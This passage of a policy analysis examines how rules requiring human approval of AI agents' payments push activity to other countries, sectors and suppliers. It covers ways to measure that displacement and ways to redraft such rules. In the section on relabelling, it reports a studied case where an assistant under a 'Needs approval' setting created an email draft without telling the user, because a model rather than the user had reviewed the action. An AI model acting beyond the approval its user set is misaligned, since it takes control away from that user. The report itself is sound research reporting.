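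Butts assumes that nobody reacts before a policy begins, as do De Nicolò and colleagues, but firms usually have months or years of warning. Suppose that between the announcement and the start date, covered payments fall from 100 to 90 and uncovered payments rise from 100 to 104. By the end of the first year, they are at 80 and 105. An analyst who uses the start date as the baseline finds a fall of 10 and a rise of 1, and reports leakage of 10% instead of the 25% measured from the announcement.

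Firms can also distort the baseline by rushing work through before a rule takes effect. If agents pay three months of invoices in the last week before approval becomes compulsory, the later fall in payments will look larger than it is.

It is too late to get a clean baseline for the AI Act, because firms have known its text since 2024, when few agents could pay for anything. The July 2026 postponement of its oversight duties offers a partial test. If firms had been moving hiring agents out of the EU to avoid the original August deadline, those moves should have slowed after the postponement.

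### When every destination is growing

Use of agents is growing so fast that the growth can hide a rule's effect. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work, increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026.

Even modest growth causes trouble. Suppose the unaffected group grows from 100 to 150, and the rule has the same effects as before.

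| Group | Before | After | Expected without the rule | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 100 | 130 | 150 | −20 |
| Uncovered | 100 | 155 | 150 | +5 |
| Unaffected | 100 | 150 | 150 | 0 |

Comparison with the third group shows that the rule did not fail, even though unsupervised payments rose everywhere, and that it did not cause all 55 extra units at the uncovered firms. But the leakage estimate depends heavily on how well the third group matches the others. If uncovered payments would have grown by 55% without the rule, leakage is zero. If they would have grown by 45%, it is 50%. In a market that can grow fivefold in five months, nobody can predict growth to within five percentage points, so a range for leakage will be more informative than a single figure.

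Growth in one activity means little without a comparison to growth in similar ones. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute tracked public MCP servers, which are software packages with tools that connect agents to outside services through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The number of servers with payment functions rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, while the number of public agent tools of all kinds grew 36-fold. If a payment rule had begun in early 2025, the rise in payment servers would have looked like a dramatic response to anyone who didn't compare it with the overall growth.

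Actions the rule doesn't cover, such as emails, provide another check, as calendar skills do for OpenClaw. If the rule is causing firms to move, those with thousands of payments a month should also move more often than those with twenty, because moving would save them more.

### When only the label changes

A supplier or user can make unsupervised activity disappear from the records without changing what the agent does. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found an example unrelated to avoiding a law. Anthropic's Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but a language model, not the user, sometimes reviewed the action. In one case, Claude created an email draft this way without telling the user. A regulator who counted settings would have recorded the draft as supervised.

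Suppose that 10 of the 20 units that disappear from the covered group are payments that software now approves and the firm logs as approved. Covered unsupervised payments have then fallen by only 10. Leakage is therefore 5 ÷ 10, or 50%, and the total has fallen by 5 instead of 15.

Relabelled payments count as displacement only if the new label lawfully takes them outside the rule. If the rule covers "AI agents" and a firm can lawfully escape it by calling the same software "workflow automation", those payments belong in the numerator. If the rule still applies, the firm is breaking it, like the French employers who declared 49 workers but had more. An inspector can look for approvals that no person could have made, such as 200 payments approved by one clerk in the same three seconds.

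### What anyone could observe in 2026

Nobody has a count of unsupervised agent payments by country. The available sources each cover part of the picture.

| Source | Destination it helps with | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Index | Products from other countries | How much anyone uses them |
| AI companies' usage studies | Internal use, large firms, some sectors | Customers who switch to another supplier |
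| Downloads of agent tools | Other countries, payment services | Private tools, and whether agents used the public ones |
| Downloads of open-weight models | Self-hosted agents | The user's country and the size of each deployment |
| Surveys of firms | Internal use | Firms that don't answer |
| Incident reports | Any destination with a duty to report | Ordinary use, and places with no such duty |
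| Regulators' registers | Firms inside the regulatory perimeter | Nearly everything outside it |

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. It was still the latest edition in June 2026, according to the project's website (AI Agent Index, 2025). It is useful for checking which products have an approval step or a stop button. It leaves out companies' internal agents, specialised agents and most agents from small developers, so it misses three of the five places an unsupervised agent might go. Websites also struggle to count agents, because only seven of the 30 in the index publish stable identifiers that a website could use to recognise them, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

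Usage studies get closer to what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool calls (single requests by a model to use a tool) from customers who build on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% looked irreversible. The 73% is probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. On the other hand, a customer's staff may review the results later, which Anthropic can't see. Anthropic also can't tell whether a financial trade that Claude ordered went through. If a customer switches to a self-hosted Qwen model, the customer's activity disappears from the data, just as it would if they had stopped using agents.

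OpenAI's data offer a rare view of internal use at a developer. Johnston and colleagues found that on 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours, while the heaviest 1% ran several agents at once for a combined total of about 71 hours or more a day. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of AI output rose from roughly 20% to 75% within a month that spring, during a company campaign to adopt it. Internal use can therefore jump that much without a rule causing it. For other companies, *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia, 2026) linked ChatGPT Enterprise records to financial data and found that adoption among American public companies was concentrated in the larger ones. Such records would be poorly suited to detecting work that had moved to a 12-person supplier.

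Surveys can reach companies that are missing from suppliers' data. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on 306 survey responses and 20 interviews with people who build agents. According to Stein, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. But many respondents skipped questions, and only 111 gave their system's stage of deployment. To measure displacement, a regulator would need to survey the same firms again after a rule took effect.

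Download counts for open-weight models are easy to obtain but can be misleading. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted 2.04 billion cumulative downloads of leading models by March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier. That count misses copies made after a download, but a software test that automatically fetches a model every night adds hundreds of downloads to it. Three quarters of the downloads were of models with under 10 billion parameters, far smaller than the best open-weight models.

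Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, could clean the data better because they had access to internal records from Hugging Face, the main site for such models. They counted one download per user per day and, for some analyses, excluded models more than a year old, which outdated software often keeps downloading. But both studies sort downloads by the country of the model's developer, and finding displacement requires the country of the user.

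Stein infers users' countries for some agent tools from the internet addresses that downloaded them. The United States accounts for about half. But the country data cover only one of the study's two download sites and end in October 2025, and downloads through a rented server abroad would count as foreign use. The project was part of a trial with Britain's financial authorities, who want early warning of agents in payment systems, and it is better suited to that than to measuring a leakage rate.

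Incident reports are better evidence of *d*, the relative harm of a displaced unit, than of how much activity has moved. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or security concerns for eight of their 30 agents, a count that may partly reflect which products researchers chose to test. Reporting duties add another bias, because if a rule requires covered firms to report failures, reported incidents will rise among them while the same failures elsewhere go unrecorded. California's annual summaries will cover only AI developers, so they won't include an ordinary firm's mistaken payment.

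Registers have a similar limit. New York's register of developers won't list the firms that use the developers' agents. Even a register of those firms could show only that a firm had left the register, not where its payments went.

### Why autonomy is harder to count than loans or trackers

Changes in human oversight of AI agents are harder to measure than changes in lending or web tracking. Banks must record the amount, date, lender and borrower for each loan, and anyone can count a website's trackers by loading the page. But a bank cannot tell from a payment whether a clerk approved it, clicked without reading, or no person was involved.

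A product's name also doesn't reliably show whether someone is using it as an agent. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of exchanges with Codex used an outside tool, but so did 21.9% of those with ChatGPT, which Johnston and colleagues treat as a conversational product. Counting Codex users would therefore miss some agents and include some plain conversations. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring autonomy from the code that runs an agent, which could help with open-source products. But many agents let users turn approval on or off, and the code alone doesn't show which setting a user chose.

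The kind of task is also a poor guide to how much autonomy an agent has. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that the autonomy developers gave their programming agents varied much more by developer than by activity. A regulator who knew that a firm used an agent for invoices would still have to ask how the staff used it. The paper also suggests, as a hypothesis for later studies, that people check approval requests less closely as they receive more of them. If so, two firms with identical approval logs could be supervising their agents very differently.

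Programming is the easiest place to observe supervision because much of the work is public, whereas payments leave no public record. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examined code changes that developers had assigned to GitHub's Copilot agent and found no human intervention in 58% of them. But someone may have read those changes carefully and found nothing to correct.

A government could estimate the share of covered firms' agent payments that no person approved to within about four percentage points by picking 500 at random and asking the firms to prove approval. It would first need a list of agent payments, which banks can't supply while agents log in as their owners. It would also have no power to demand proof from a subsidiary abroad. The fall in covered activity is therefore much easier to measure than the rise elsewhere. The GDPR study of cloud storage had a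 similar gap because it left out the multinationals most able to move their data.

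## Writing a rule that displaces less

Even if a government cannot count the agents that move out of a rule's reach, it can write the rule to give fewer of them a reason to move. The example rule does not specify where it applies, and it requires the same approval for a €5 stationery order as for a €50,000 contract. Lawmakers could fix both problems, but each fix would have drawbacks.

### Attach the duty to the customer

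If a duty depends on where the customer is, not where the supplier is based, a supplier has no reason to move its head office to avoid it. If the duty covers only customers in the jurisdiction that imposes it, the supplier also has no reason to move foreign customers' accounts elsewhere, as Facebook did under the GDPR. But French law would then not protect a French supplier's customers in Brazil.

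The weak point is enforcement against firms with no office or staff in the country. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database from photos on the internet. France's data protection authority fined it €20 million in 2022, then added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not shown that it had complied. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview, which said it had no office or customers in the EU, called the Dutch decision unenforceable.

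A rule is easier to enforce against a supplier of payment agents, because the supplier has paying customers in the country and the government can forbid them to use its agents. Experience with cross-border enforcement still helps. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries' capacity for such enforcement partly by whether they have carried out joint investigations or issued decisions against foreign AI providers since 2024. A country that has done neither should expect less from a rule that applies outside its borders.

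Lawmakers could go further and apply the duty wherever an agent's actions have effects. A Texan company whose agent cancels an order with a supplier in Lyon would then have to follow French law, even if it had never sold anything in France. People abroad have had no vote on such a law, and their governments may resist it. In 2012 the EU began to charge airlines for emissions along the whole length of flights to and from Europe, including the part over other countries. China forbade its airlines to take part, and the US Congress passed a law that let the government do the same. That November the European Commission proposed to suspend the charge for flights to and from places outside Europe. For payments, the customer test gives up little of the protection that an effects rule would offer, because the person most likely to lose from an agent's mistake is the one whose money it spends.

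### Regulate the activity, whoever performs it

If a rule applies to every business that makes payments, as the EU's confirmation rule does, customers can't escape it by switching from a bank to an app. An oversight rule for AI agents should bind the firm whose money the agent spends, so that the firm can't avoid the rule by hiring a small supplier.

The hard part of writing the rule is defining which software it covers. Firms can escape a narrow definition by relabeling their software, but a definition that covers all software that pays without a person's approval would include a standing order for the rent, which nobody needs to supervise. A better definition could cover software that picks the payee, the amount or the date, and leave out payments for which a person fixed all three beforehand.

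An activity rule also imposes duties on businesses that no financial regulator has inspected, such as dental practices. Unless the regulator gets more inspectors, the rule will go largely unenforced in those sectors.

### Have regulators apply each other's rules

Under reciprocity, regulators apply each other's rules. It would have made foreign banks' London branches follow Britain's capital requirements for British loans instead of their home countries' lower ones.

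Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital that followed the financial crisis, includes such an arrangement for the countercyclical buffer, extra capital that a country can require when lending grows dangerously fast. Under the Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum*, the buffer ranges from zero to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, and the rate depends on where the borrower is. A bank that lends in several countries holds a buffer set at the weighted average of their rates.

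Suppose a bank's only assets are €8 billion of loans at home, where the buffer is zero, and €2 billion of loans in a neighbouring country that sets it at 2.5%. Every loan carries a risk weight of 100%.

Buffer rate = (0.8 × 0%) + (0.2 × 2.5%) = 0.5%

Extra capital = 0.5% × €10 billion = €50 million

A local bank with €2 billion of loans in the neighbouring country needs the same €50 million, so the buffer gives the foreign bank no advantage. Without reciprocity, the foreign bank would need nothing extra.

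The system has been fully in force since January 2019, according to the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)* page. Only the committee's members must reciprocate one another's buffers, and only up to 2.5%. They do not have to reciprocate buffers that target a single sector, such as mortgages. The ECB (2019) examined the case for extending compulsory reciprocity to these sectoral buffers. A rule on agents' payments would be similarly narrow, so governments would probably have to negotiate reciprocity for it separately.

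Reciprocity also has side effects. In the model in *The Cross-border Effects of Bank Capital Regulation*, countries that apply each other's rules compete for a limited supply of bank capital, so each is likely to set its capital buffer too high in normal times and too low in bad ones. This may matter less for agents, because clerks who can approve payments are less scarce than bank capital.

A larger problem is that borrowers can move when banks can't. Imbierowicz, Loeffler and colleagues, in *When foreign capital buffers come home*, followed German companies with subsidiaries in 29 countries, ten of which introduced a buffer between 2014 and 2019. Germany's own buffer stayed at zero. For each percentage point of buffer in the host country:

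- bank credit to the subsidiary there fell by about 10.6%;
- the German parent's own loans to that subsidiary rose by about 36%, enough to replace all the lost credit;
- the parent borrowed about 4% more from banks and 15% more from other lenders in Germany.

The parent's risk of default also rose by roughly a quarter. The banks had followed the rule, but the risk that the buffer was meant to contain had moved to Germany. The host country's supervisor could see the fall in lending and the German supervisor could see the new borrowing, but neither could see the loan between parent and subsidiary that connected the two.

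A company could move its AI agent outside a rule's reach by using a foreign affiliate. For example, a company in Lyon could have its parent in Texas pay its suppliers, then reimburse the parent once a month with a single approved payment. To prevent this, a rule has to count payments that a foreign affiliate makes on a domestic company's behalf.

### Why a change of legal form would not have been enough

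Some foreign banks had both a subsidiary under British capital rules and a branch outside them, and could move loans from one to the other. If all the leakage had happened inside such groups, Britain could have stopped it with a simpler rule than reciprocity, by making each foreign bank choose between a subsidiary and a branch.

In *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied*, Aiyar, Calomiris and colleagues (2014) tested this by matching branches with their parent companies. They calculated how much of the fall in regulated lending the branches offset after a one-point rise in capital requirements.

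| Which branches lent more | Whose requirement had risen | Share of the lost lending they replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Branches without a sister subsidiary in Britain | Other banks' | 22.1% |
| Branches with a sister subsidiary | The sister's | 12.9% |
| Branches with a sister subsidiary | Other banks' | 8.1% |
| All branches | | 43.1% |

Banning banks from having both a branch and a subsidiary could have stopped at most the 12.9 points of leakage, leaving about 30%. An individual branch did react more strongly to its sister subsidiary's requirement than to other banks' requirements, but only 21 of the 117 branches had a sister subsidiary.

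The total leakage estimate of 43.1% is higher than the one third in the researchers' other paper because here they estimated each kind of branch separately. It also depends on their assumption that regulated lending fell by 5.7%. If it fell by 8%, the top of the range in the other paper, total leakage would be about 31%.

Legal form does matter for some kinds of lending. In *On a tight leash*, Danisewicz, Reinhardt and Sowerbutts (2015) studied how foreign banks in Britain responded when their home countries tightened capital rules. Branches cut the growth of their lending to other banks by 6.3 percentage points more than subsidiaries of the same group did. The study found no difference between branches and subsidiaries in lending to other borrowers.

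A government could require foreign suppliers of AI agents to set up a local subsidiary, which would at least give inspectors a local company to contact. But customers who wanted to avoid approvals could still go to a supplier that the rule didn't cover.

### Place duties on intermediaries

Even a self-hosted agent usually needs a bank, and often rented computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes legally requiring companies that rent out computing power to protect AI models from theft, record how much computing each customer uses, verify customers and their activities, and cut off those who break the rules. Airlines already do similar work when they check passengers' identities, as do banks when they look for money laundering.

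The proposal built on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to make hosts identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The nearest American measure now in force is the export rule of 19 November 2026 on data centres that serve Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster explains that it also applies when an operator buys chips for another purpose and later uses them to serve those companies, so operators need to keep checking who their customers are. The rule doesn't require anyone to supervise an agent. It also formally scrapped most of a January 2025 rule, including a category for controlling exports of model weights. The government is taking comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027.

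Computing hosts are poorly placed to enforce approvals. Heim and colleagues thought that hosts could probably tell from billing and technical data whether a customer was training a large model, but could not check finer details without access to the customer's code and data. An agent that pays 300 invoices a month looks to a host like any other small customer.

Payment firms are better placed because they handle the action itself, although people will try to disguise it. In 2006 the United States banned gambling businesses from accepting payments for unlawful online bets and required payment firms to block them. PartyGaming, which was listed in London, stopped taking American players' money within weeks. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, which were privately owned, carried on. In 2011 American prosecutors accused them of disguising players' payments as purchases from fake online shops supposedly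 selling goods such as jewellery and golf balls. The duty therefore removed a cautious company and left part of the market to companies willing to take more risk, which could raise *d*, the relative harm of a displaced unit.

A bank could reduce the incentive to disguise agents by giving them their own login, with limits on whom they can pay and how much. Owners would have a reason to use it if the bank covered more of the losses from mistakes made through that login. Shops and other platforms could accept the same login.

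The main objection to intermediary duties is surveillance. A host that records what every customer's software does creates records that officials may misuse or criminals may steal. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep data on everyone's communications for at least six months, because it interfered too much with privacy. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the privacy problem and limit their proposal to customers who use enormous amounts of computing. A rule for all agents would lose that protection. Heim and colleagues also warn that AI work could move to countries with less oversight unless many governments adopt the scheme.

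An agent and model running on a home computer don't even have a host. A government could observe the agent's deletions only by putting monitoring software on a private machine, which would be hard to justify when the files belong to the machine's owner.

### Certify the country instead of the company

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries. A country would qualify if its AI rules met shared standards and it enforced those rules. Certified countries would ban imports of goods if the goods or their supply chains incorporated AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to uncertified countries. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major countries could start the scheme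 and that the trade restrictions would push others to join. Military AI would be exempt.

This would make a move to a lax country much less attractive, because the supplier would lose its customers in every certified country. In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration decided in May 2021 that Mexico's aviation authority no longer met international safety standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023, when the authority regained its rating. The pressure seems to have worked, but it fell on airlines that had not caused the problem. A careful AI supplier in an uncertified country would be in the same position.

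Supply chains would be harder to police than flights, because a customs officer couldn't tell by looking at a shirt whether the factory's AI purchasing agent had ordered the cotton without supervision.

Governments have not created the organisation, and even the recognition of ordinary certificates is at an early stage. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that the international networks through which countries accept each other's accredited certificates still need to be extended to AI.

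### Phase duties in by size

French firms stopped at 49 employees, at least on paper, because the fiftieth brought several duties at once. An oversight rule can create a similar sudden jump in costs. Suppose a rule requires firms to approve every payment their agents make, at €1 per approval, but exempts firms whose agents make up to 1,000 payments a month. A firm with 1,000 payments spends nothing on approvals. With one more, it has to approve all of them, which costs €1,001 a month, so it has a strong incentive to send the extra payment through somebody else.

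If every firm's first 1,000 payments are exempt from approval, the next one costs €1 to approve. A firm with 50,000 payments still has to approve 49,000, or 98% of them. Lawmakers would need to count affiliated companies together, since a firm could otherwise split itself up to get several exemptions.

Duties that increase with a company's size can arrive too late if the company grows fast. American bank rules become stricter at several asset thresholds, with time to adjust between them. Silicon Valley Bank's assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review partly blamed lighter standards for banks of that size and slow supervision as the bank grew. An agent supplier can grow faster than a bank, so a rule should measure its size by last month's payments instead of last year's revenue.

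### Lower the cost of complying, or drop the rule

If a rule costs less to follow, firms have less reason to avoid it by moving elsewhere, including to places the government doesn't know about. The example rule costs a firm with 10,000 payments a month €120,000 a year. Suppose lawmakers require approval only for payments that go to a new payee or exceed €1,000, and these make up 5% of the total. A clerk could spend five minutes on each of the 500 payments a month, and the rule would cost the firm €20,000 a year. The software seller who earned €80,000 in the country, and would have left under the original rule, would keep €60,000 and stay.

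The rule would then allow the other 95% of payments to go unsupervised. This is worthwhile only if most of the harm comes from large payments and unfamiliar payees. A government could check whether it does in banks' fraud and error records. The rule would also have to add up payments to the same payee, or agents would split a €3,000 bill into four smaller payments to stay under the limit.

Common standards can lower costs for suppliers that sell in several countries. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) proposes a standard label, somewhat like a food label, that would carry comparable data about an AI system across borders. It also warns that such standards can shut out small firms and firms from poorer countries if they lack the staff to comply.

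Some rules are not worth repairing. Suppose approval prevents only a tenth of the harm from payments that stay under the rule, and a third of payments move elsewhere. If the displaced payments become 20% more harmful than before, they cancel the benefit, even before counting the clerks' wages. A government in that position should drop the approval duty. Evidence that activity has moved is not enough by itself to justify dropping a rule, although American regulators relied on such evidence when they withdrew their guidance on leveraged loans.

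### Arbitrage against fragmentation

Governments that try to stop regulatory arbitrage may divide the market instead. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat this as the central trade-off in AI regulation. When each country has its own rules, companies can look for the lightest. When countries respond by extending their laws abroad or restricting foreign systems, companies may have to build a separate product for each market or leave some of them.

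Their ProMarket article describes this as a game in which a government regulates and companies comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or enforces more strongly, for instance by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. Companies may then withdraw from the market. Harmonised rules would avoid much of this. Countries' merger rules did move closer together, because a single country could block a large international merger at great cost. But Lancieri and colleagues think worldwide agreement on AI is unlikely soon. They expect countries to insist on their own rules in areas such as computing infrastructure, and to cooperate where the benefits are clear.

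Divided markets can also hurt companies that never meant to avoid regulation. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* points out that start-ups may lack the money to satisfy conflicting rules at once. It adds that companies can base themselves in a permissive country and still reach a restrictive one through intermediaries. So dividing markets can create new opportunities for regulatory arbitrage as well as close old ones.

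The trade-off is mild for an approval step, which a supplier can switch on for customers in one country, but much harsher for bans on imports from uncertified countries. A government worried about wrongly paid invoices should therefore start with the customer test and a cheaper duty, and save certification for dangers serious enough to justify splitting the market.

### The example rule, redrafted

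A new version could read as follows, with amounts that a government would need to test:

1. The rule covers software that chooses a payee, an amount or a payment date, accepts a contract, or permanently deletes business records.
2. The duty binds the person or business whose money, contract or records are at stake, if they live or are established in the country. It includes anything a foreign affiliate does on their behalf.
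3. A person must approve payments and contracts if the other party is new or the month's total with that party exceeds €1,000. A person must also approve any deletion of business records that nobody can reverse.
4. The first €2,000 of such payments and contracts each month needs no approval. Affiliated companies share one allowance.
5. Companies that sell agents to users in the country must include an approval step that users can't switch off, wherever the seller is based.
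6. Banks and payment firms must offer agents a separate login and confirm with a person any payment through it that needs approval. Computing hosts have no duty to monitor agents.
7. The regulator accepts assessments from countries with equivalent rules, and makes domestic sellers follow those countries' rules when they serve customers there.

The redraft narrows each of the five exits, but some activity can still get out, and some of the remaining gaps are deliberate.

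| Destination | What the redraft changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries | A seller's move makes no difference, and a parent's payments for a domestic company count | Purchasing that a multinational really transfers to a foreign business |
| Unregulated sectors | Banks, payment apps and other firms' agents need the same approvals | Actions outside the list, such as emails |
| Internal company use | Agents that a firm builds for itself are covered | No legal exit, but breaches that outsiders rarely see |
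| Small firms | The customer's duty stays the same when a small supplier runs the agent | Each user's monthly allowance |
| Self-hosted open-weight agents | Banks confirm payments made through an agent's login | Agents that log in as their owners, cryptocurrency payments, contracts accepted by email, and deletions of private files |
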